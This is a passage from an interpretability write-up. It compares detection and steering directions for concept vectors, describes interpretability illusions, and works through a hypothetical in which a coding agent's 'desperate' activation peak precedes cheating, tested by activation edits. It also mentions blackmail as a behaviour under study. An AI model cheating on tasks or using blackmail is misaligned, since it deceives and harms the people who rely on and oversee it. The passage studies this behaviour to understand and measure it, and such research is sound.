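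These results are about word choice, so they are only indirect evidence about blackmail or cheating. A vector might make desperate words more likely without affecting the decision, or the reverse. The word lists probably also include some unrelated words, because a token counted as expressing a concept if it appeared in the concept's training examples and in none of the 243 neutral ones.

Sadeghi and Becker approached the same problem with their family of directions, which moves from the discriminant towards the difference of means as λ grows. They again held the side effect fixed.

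Detection worked best where λ was about equal to τ, the average variance per dimension within each group. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 there and 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times τ, which is much closer to the difference of means. The next table gives the effect of steering with λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of steering with the difference of means. Each range covers the three models.

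| Concept | Detection and steering used different texts | Detection and steering used the same kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 21–64% | 19–130% |
| Sentiment | 76–100% | 22–54% |

For sentiment, the detection direction looked almost as good for steering until Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts. The 130% figure comes from Gemma, where matching the prompts cut the effect of the difference of means to about a third, so the detection direction looks strong mainly because the difference of means became weaker. An intermediate direction initially steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts were matched. The gap between the best detection direction and the best steering direction remained in all three models.

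Much of this follows from a simple approximation, that the behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the difference of means. At λ = τ, the detection direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and a push along the detection direction could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effect. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the detection direction would have 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of the effect of the difference of means.

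Sadeghi and Becker also tested scoring a text by the highest peak in its curve. They learned each direction from the activation at the last token of a text, then scored every token and kept the maximum. Compared with scoring only the last token, this lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. They didn't test directions learned from all tokens, so the result doesn't show that scoring every token is always worse.

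They also used linear maps to transfer directions between models. The transferred detection directions kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC that the target model's own directions achieved, while the transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Reproducing a curve in a second model is therefore weak evidence that the vector will influence that model's behaviour. Hong's results for emotion vectors in Llama also suggest this.

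### When an edit works through an unused pathway

An edit at the peak can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks desperation, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects whether the model cheats, but it is always zero in ordinary runs. The concept vector v = (1, 1) then detects desperation through the first coordinate, but adding v to the activation affects cheating only through the second.

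At a peak, the activation is (6, 0), and in a calm run it is (0, 0). Removing the component along v changes (6, 0) to (3, −3). The second coordinate is now −3, so the model cheats less. That coordinate is 0 in ordinary runs, so the drop in cheating doesn't show that desperation had been driving the cheating.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Replacing the whole activation can expose it. If the researcher replaces (6, 0) with the calm activation, (0, 0), the second coordinate stays at zero and the model cheats as often as before. An edit along v is therefore suspicious if it has a much larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

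In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even good explanations can meet the definition of such an illusion, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They are right that meeting the definition doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong, since a useful concept vector will often have some part that later layers ignore. It matters more whether the part those layers do use also varies with the concept in ordinary runs. In the example it doesn't, so the edit doesn't show why the unedited model cheats.

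### One peak through every test

Suppose a coding agent writes "There is only one attempt left", and the "desperate" score at "left" is 7 standard deviations above average. A predictor given the same text predicts a score of 4, which leaves a remainder of 3. The remainders have a standard deviation of 1. The researcher found the peak by searching 171 emotions over 1,000 tokens, and a search that size would turn up about 231 remainders at least this large by chance, so the unexplained part of the peak is unremarkable.

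The researcher therefore chooses this emotion and this sentence in advance and collects 200 new runs in which the agent writes the sentence. The mean remainder at "left" is 2.1. None of 999 vectors with shuffled labels gives a mean that high, so p = 0.001 and chance is no longer a good explanation.

The agent goes on to cheat in 80 of the 200 runs. The mean remainder is 2.6 in those runs and 1.8 in the other 120. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the difference of 0.8 has a standard error of

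√(1/80 + 1/120) ≈ 0.14

The score is clearly higher before cheating. To test whether it contributes to the cheating, the researcher cuts each run off at "left" and has the model continue it five times under each condition, which gives 1,000 continuations per condition.

| Change to the activations | Continuations in which the agent cheats |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Subtract the peak's excess at "left" | 31% |
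| Make the same subtraction at a matched token | 38% |
| Make an equally large random change at "left" | 39% |
| Replace the whole activation at "left" with one from a run with four attempts left | 27% |
| Subtract "desperate" at every later token too | 10% |

Editing the peak lowers the rate by 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13. That is 7 points more than the same edit at the matched token (3 to 11) and 8 points more than the random change (4 to 12). With only 100 continuations per condition, the interval for the 9-point fall would have run from about −4 to 22, too wide to show whether the edit lowered the rate.

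Replacing the whole activation lowers the rate by 13 points, compared with 9 for the narrow edit, so there is no sign that the narrow edit relied on an unused pathway. If replacing the whole activation had left the rate at 40%, the 9-point fall would have been suspect.

Subtracting "desperate" at every later token as well lowers the rate by 30 points. A researcher who ran only this test might attribute the whole drop to the peak, although editing the peak alone produces less than a third of it. The peak is both text-driven and causal. The words account for more than half of its height, and the activation at "left" makes the agent somewhat more likely to cheat. Without that activation, the agent would still cheat in almost a third of continuations.
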